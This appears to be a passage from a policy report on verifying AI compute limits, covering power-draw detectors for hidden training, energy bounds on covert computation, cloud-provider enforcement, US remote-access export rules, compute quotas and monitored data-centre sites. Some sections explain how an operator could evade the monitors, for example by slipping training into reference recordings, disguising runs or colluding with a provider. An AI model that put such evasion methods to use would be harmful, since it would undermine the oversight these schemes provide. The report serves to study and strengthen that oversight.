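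The model flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. Kimpson then ran it as a continuous monitor that raised an alarm when the model flagged three of five successive windows. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of hidden training in the test, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

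The false-alarm result is weaker than it looks, because the GPU was idle for all but about half an hour of those 8.8 hours and one alarm is too few to establish a rate. If every GPU in a 10,000-chip data centre did produce one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would get more than 1,100 an hour. An alarm shows only that the work was undeclared, so an undeclared but harmless scientific program would trigger one as readily as secret training.

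### When the reference recording is wrong

The monitor relies on reference recordings of permitted work, which have to come from the operator's own chip. An operator who secretly trains a model during the recording can cause the monitor to classify training as permitted.

Kimpson tested this by adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the threshold. The monitor then missed every window of the hidden run that most resembled permitted work. It also flagged permitted work less often than before, so an inspector would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

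An accidental omission from the reference can be easier to notice. When Kimpson left idle time out of the reference altogether, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of the GPU's idle time. But when he left idle time out of the model and kept it in the recordings used to set the threshold, the monitor raised no alarm and missed all 188 hidden episodes.

Inspectors can test a monitor by running a known training job and checking that the monitor raises an alarm. This would have exposed the monitor that missed all 188 episodes, because it flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training. But the monitor with 90 seconds of training in its threshold recordings would have passed, because it still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training. The test job therefore has to resemble permitted work as closely as the disguised training does. Inspectors would also need to supervise the original recording closely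 enough to be sure that the operator was not training. The recording would have to cover several days, because a monitor with references from a single session wrongly flagged 29% of the inference recorded on other days.

Kimpson also tried two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp published. The one that had learned from their disguised examples labelled every recording of his model reading a prompt as training. The other mislabelled only 2.4% of those recordings but missed one of his disguised runs completely. High accuracy on one team's recordings therefore doesn't guarantee similar accuracy on another's, even with the same type of GPU.

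Neither study tested an operator who could examine the detector and adjust the disguise until it worked. Both used a single GPU, whereas a frontier training run uses thousands.

### How much work a power reading can miss

A regulator may also want to know how much computation took place, regardless of its type. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden computation would be consistent with an electricity reading. The reading alone can't determine the amount, because the energy needed for one operation depends on the format of the numbers, their values, the chip's voltage and where the data are stored, all of which the operator controls.

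Suppose an operator declares *D* operations, and each could honestly use anything from *r*₁ to *r*₂ units of energy. The regulator has to accept a total based on *r*₂. A cheater can do the declared work at *r*₁ and spend the difference on hidden operations, which cost *q* each. If *E* is the uncertainty about the energy the chip uses for everything else, the number of hidden operations *H* satisfies

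*H* ≤ ((*r*₂ − *r*₁)*D* + *E*) / *q*

Kimpson and colleagues measured these quantities on an NVIDIA A100, which can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. A declared 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), a hidden 8-bit operation used as little as 0.51, and the uncertainty about everything else was 41.2 joules a second. If the declared work takes up 42% of the chip's capacity, it amounts to 131 trillion operations a second, and the formula gives

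(1.09 × 131 + 41.2) / 0.51 ≈ 361 trillion

hidden operations a second. These would fit in the remaining 58% of the time, because the chip performs 8-bit operations twice as fast. The hidden work could therefore equal 1.16 times the chip's full 16-bit capacity.

The upper bound of 1.16 assumes the cheater has every advantage at once. In an experiment, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity while using the same total energy as an honest run. The true maximum for this chip is therefore probably between 0.41 and 1.16, so total energy alone is a poor limit on hidden work.

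The hidden operations that used the least energy were multiplications by zero, which are useless for training a model. Operations from a real language model used at least 2.53 picojoules each. Using that figure in the same calculation lowers the worst case to about 0.40. The bound falls to 0.059 if the regulator can also repeat the declared work on its own hardware, observe the chip's clock speed and rule out some idle states. But the regulator has no reliable way to observe the clock speed, and repeating the work barely helps without it.

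These results are consistent with the high detection rates in the other two studies, because the bound uses only the total energy, while the detectors use the pattern of the current over time. A cheater who matched the total would still have to reproduce the pattern of permitted work to evade the detectors. The bound has a practical weakness, though, because Kimpson and colleagues measured energy with the A100's built-in counter, which a regulator couldn't trust if the operator were hostile.

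A detailed recording from a sensor might also reveal trade secrets. Other researchers have recovered the structure of neural networks from a GPU's magnetic emissions. Gargiulo and Kulp found that cutting the number of measurements by a factor of 256 hardly affected their classifier, so a regulator could record much less detail. Nobody has shown how much a competitor could still learn from the less detailed recording.

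### When the chips are rented

A sensor can detect a violation, but something else has to stop it. When a company rents computing power, the cloud provider can do this, because the customer never holds the chip and has to log in through the provider's systems. The provider can close the account within minutes. Its login and scheduling systems are the enforcement point, much like the gateway in front of a company database, so the chips need no special circuits.

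The provider is still the operator, so this works only if the regulator trusts the provider more than the customer. That trust can be partial. For example, *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) describes a secure version of Kubernetes, widely used software that distributes work across a cluster of machines. Its security depends on the cloud company, as the physical host of the hardware, not probing the memory or swapping components. It does not depend on trusting the company's administrators or its hypervisor, the software that runs customers' virtual machines, because encrypted memory and attestation protect the customer from both.

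A regulator could use the same division between decision and enforcement. In C8s, each machine compares a program's hash with a signed list and rejects any program that isn't on it, even if the cluster's scheduling software assigned that program to the machine. If the authoriser signed the list, a corrupt administrator could not add a forbidden program using software alone.

Asad and colleagues don't try to prevent denial of service, so the provider can still shut down a virtual machine or refuse to start a job. They treat this as a limitation for customers, but a regulator would want the provider to keep that power.

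The encryption also prevents the provider from reading a customer's code or data to find out what the customer is doing. The provider can still count the customer's chips and hours, so it can enforce a limit on the amount of computing more easily than a ban on a particular use.

### US rules on remote access

For years, US export controls covered selling chips but not renting time on them. In January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), BIS still did not consider cloud computing services to be exports. A Chinese company that could not buy an NVIDIA chip could legally use one in Malaysia.

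BIS changed this in an interim final rule issued on 16 November 2026. Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries* reports that overseas data centres will need a licence to give remote access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres must also investigate whether anyone in those places directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. The rule takes effect when the Federal Register publishes it, and the public has 60 days to comment.

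Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s.

Head Topics' *US tightens AI chip export rules* reports that data centres with existing Chinese customers will have 90 days to get a licence or face future export restrictions. The licence requirement does not cover systems used by online retailers and social media companies, because the department considers them less of a threat. The exemption could matter because Alibaba, an online retailer, and ByteDance, TikTok's developer, are also among China's leading AI developers. China's foreign ministry called the US move economic coercion and promised "necessary measures", according to The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia*.

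Two bills on remote access were also before Congress:

- The Remote Access Security Act would explicitly authorise BIS to license remote access to controlled chips and to punish violations. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. It was still a bill in early December, when the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reported that several lawmakers wanted to attach it and other chip proposals to the annual defence bill. NVIDIA had said in July that it could have a material impact on its business.
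- The Cloud Security Act would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) covers its introduction on 26 June by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar.

The first bill would still matter now that BIS has issued its rule, because it would write the power into law instead of leaving it to the department's interpretation. The second bill would be much weaker, because a provider that wanted to keep a valuable customer could choose not to report that customer.

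### Quotas for computing power

A limit on how many chips a customer can use at once doesn't limit the customer's total computation over time. At the rate assumed earlier for an H100, a customer just below the BIS threshold could reach the European Union's 10²⁵-operation threshold in a little over a year.

ChangHee Kim, a specialist in export compliance, proposes counting the total AI computation that an actor uses over time, which Kim calls a compute quota in the Korea Economic Institute's *Redefining National Security Governance through Access and Compute*. Kim compares an organisation that trains a model on 100 GPUs for six months with one that tests the same GPUs for two days. A limit on the number of GPUs would treat them alike, although the first does about 90 times as much computation.

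An export licence would state who may use how much computing power, for what purpose and over what period. The data centre would enforce those terms under zero-trust rules, checking each request for access against the user's identity, nationality and project. It would refuse further access once the quota ran out. This works like a chip's usage allowance, except that the data centre keeps the count and adds up each user's usage across chips.

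Kim would apply the strictest checks to sensitive models, large-scale training and defence work. Trusted research institutions in allied countries could have higher limits, with oversight relying more on later audits. Kim wants the United States and South Korea to set up a working group on common standards, then try the quotas in a few high-risk fields. Kim acknowledges that computation is an imperfect measure of risk, since an actor's capability also depends on its data, engineers and model design.

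The hardest part would probably be identifying the user. A company could rent from three providers, or set up three subsidiaries, each with its own quota. Regulators would need to combine the providers' records and trace who owned each customer. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence can report where a provider's chips are, but not which company controls a customer's account.

### If the provider and customer collude

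All these rules depend on an honest provider. A provider that wanted to help a prohibited customer could accept a false name, understate the customer's use or supply machines that don't appear in the official records. Because it physically holds the hardware, it could also use attacks that C8s leaves out of scope, including TEE.fail, Battering RAM and BadRAM (Asad et al.).

| Safeguard | Who runs it | What a colluding provider could do |
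|---|---|---|
| Identity checks and usage records | Provider | Falsify them |
| Closing an account | Provider | Leave it open |
| Attestation from rented machines | Provider's hardware | Extract a key and sign false reports |
| Licence check in the chip | Authoriser and chip | Try to defeat it, with full physical access |
| Current sensor on declared machines | Regulator | Tamper with the sensor or its reference, or use undeclared machines |

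The threat of losing future chip supplies should deter a large provider with many lawful customers. It is much weaker against a company set up to serve one prohibited customer, which may already have all the chips it needs. Governments suspect providers as well as their customers. On 13 November, according to The Business Times, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four government agencies had favoured putting Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, on a trade blacklist, but the Commerce Department, which was in charge, had not. Megaspeed said it complied with the law.

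### Gathering chips in monitored sites

If a regulator trusts neither the provider nor its customers, it can station its own inspectors where the chips are housed. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Seven of the eight include on-site inspectors, and four include measurements from outside the chip. One proposal would gather all the relevant chips in monitored facilities.

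In the arrangement that Koopmanschap and Barten consider sufficient, inspectors initially have continuing physical access to the chips. Cameras, power sensors and network sensors record how the operator uses the chips, and inspectors repeat some of the declared work to check the results. If they can't verify what some chips are doing, the operator has to switch those chips off, and the inspectors confirm that they stay off. As a last resort, someone cuts the power to the whole site.

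A site's power supply is much simpler to control than thousands of circuits inside chips. But the government that signed the agreement also controls the territory around the site. If it expels the inspectors and restores the power, the chips will work again. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility, not such questions of sovereignty. A monitored site can give other countries early warning that a government has broken an agreement, but it may not be able to physically stop a state that is willing to use force on its own territory.

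### MIRI's design for rival states

MIRI's working draft describes how such monitoring could work between countries as hostile as the United States and China. It assumes that a government and all its companies may conspire to break the agreement, and that the foreign inspectors may try to steal the companies' secrets. The monitored country is the operator here, and the other country is the verifier. The draft proposes these steps:

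1. A simple device supplied by the verifier copies all traffic that enters or leaves a group of servers.
2. The device computes hashes of the traffic and sends only the hashes out of the building. The operator computes the same hashes from its own copy, to check that the device isn't leaking anything else.
3. The operator stores the traffic, or keeps the means to reproduce it, along with a list of what each part was for.
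4. Later, the verifier chooses some of the hashes at random. The operator has to put the matching traffic into an isolated group of computers inside the facility.
5. Each country's own computers in that group repeat the declared work and check it against the rules. They release a result only if they agree.

The operator commits to hashes of a record before it knows which parts the verifier will check. If it later alters the record, the hashes will no longer match. The confidential data never leave the building, even in encrypted form.

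Neither country has to trust the other's chips. MIRI considers it almost impossible to build a complex processor that two rival states would both trust, and cites three decades of largely unsuccessful attempts in nuclear arms control. Both sides need to trust only much simpler parts, such as optical splitters, which divide a light signal between two glass fibres and which an inspector can examine under a microscope.

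The design works only if all communication with the servers passes through the monitored link. Guards, cameras and sensors would have to monitor the cables, the building's perimeter and everyone who enters. Radio and sound sensors would check for hidden transmissions. The design removes the need to trust the chip maker, the operator's software or a shared security processor, but it makes physical security more important.

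A hash may fail to match because of cheating, a software bug or a memory error, so a mismatch doesn't prove a violation. The agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every mismatch as one, but they can't accept every excuse either, because operators could then cheat safely. MIRI wants both sides to agree on an investigation procedure in advance, but doesn't specify the details.

### Intrusion, cost and hidden sites

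MIRI aims for a system that costs less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, of the price of the hardware it monitors. For 10,000 H100s at $30,000 each, that would mean less than $30 million, or ideally $3 million. These are targets, not estimates from a working system. Cost is also a reason to gather the chips together, since guards and cameras are easier to pay for at ten large sites than at a thousand small ones.

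Political objections may be a bigger obstacle. A company that rents out chips already has to know who its customers are, so checking their ownership is a modest extra demand. A sensor on each power cable is more intrusive, particularly if a foreign inspector has to supervise its reference recordings. MIRI's design would put a rival's equipment on the network links of a country's most valuable data centres. Governments might accept this to verify a treaty they all badly wanted, but it would be disproportionate for checking whether a distributor had resold a few hundred chips.

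None of these measures applies to a site that inspectors don't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if dangerous models came to need less computation, enforcement would fail first at hidden facilities. They report that Epoch AI has located about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, using public sources and looking only for large facilities. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them.

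Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A site just below that size could perform 10²⁵ operations in about a month.
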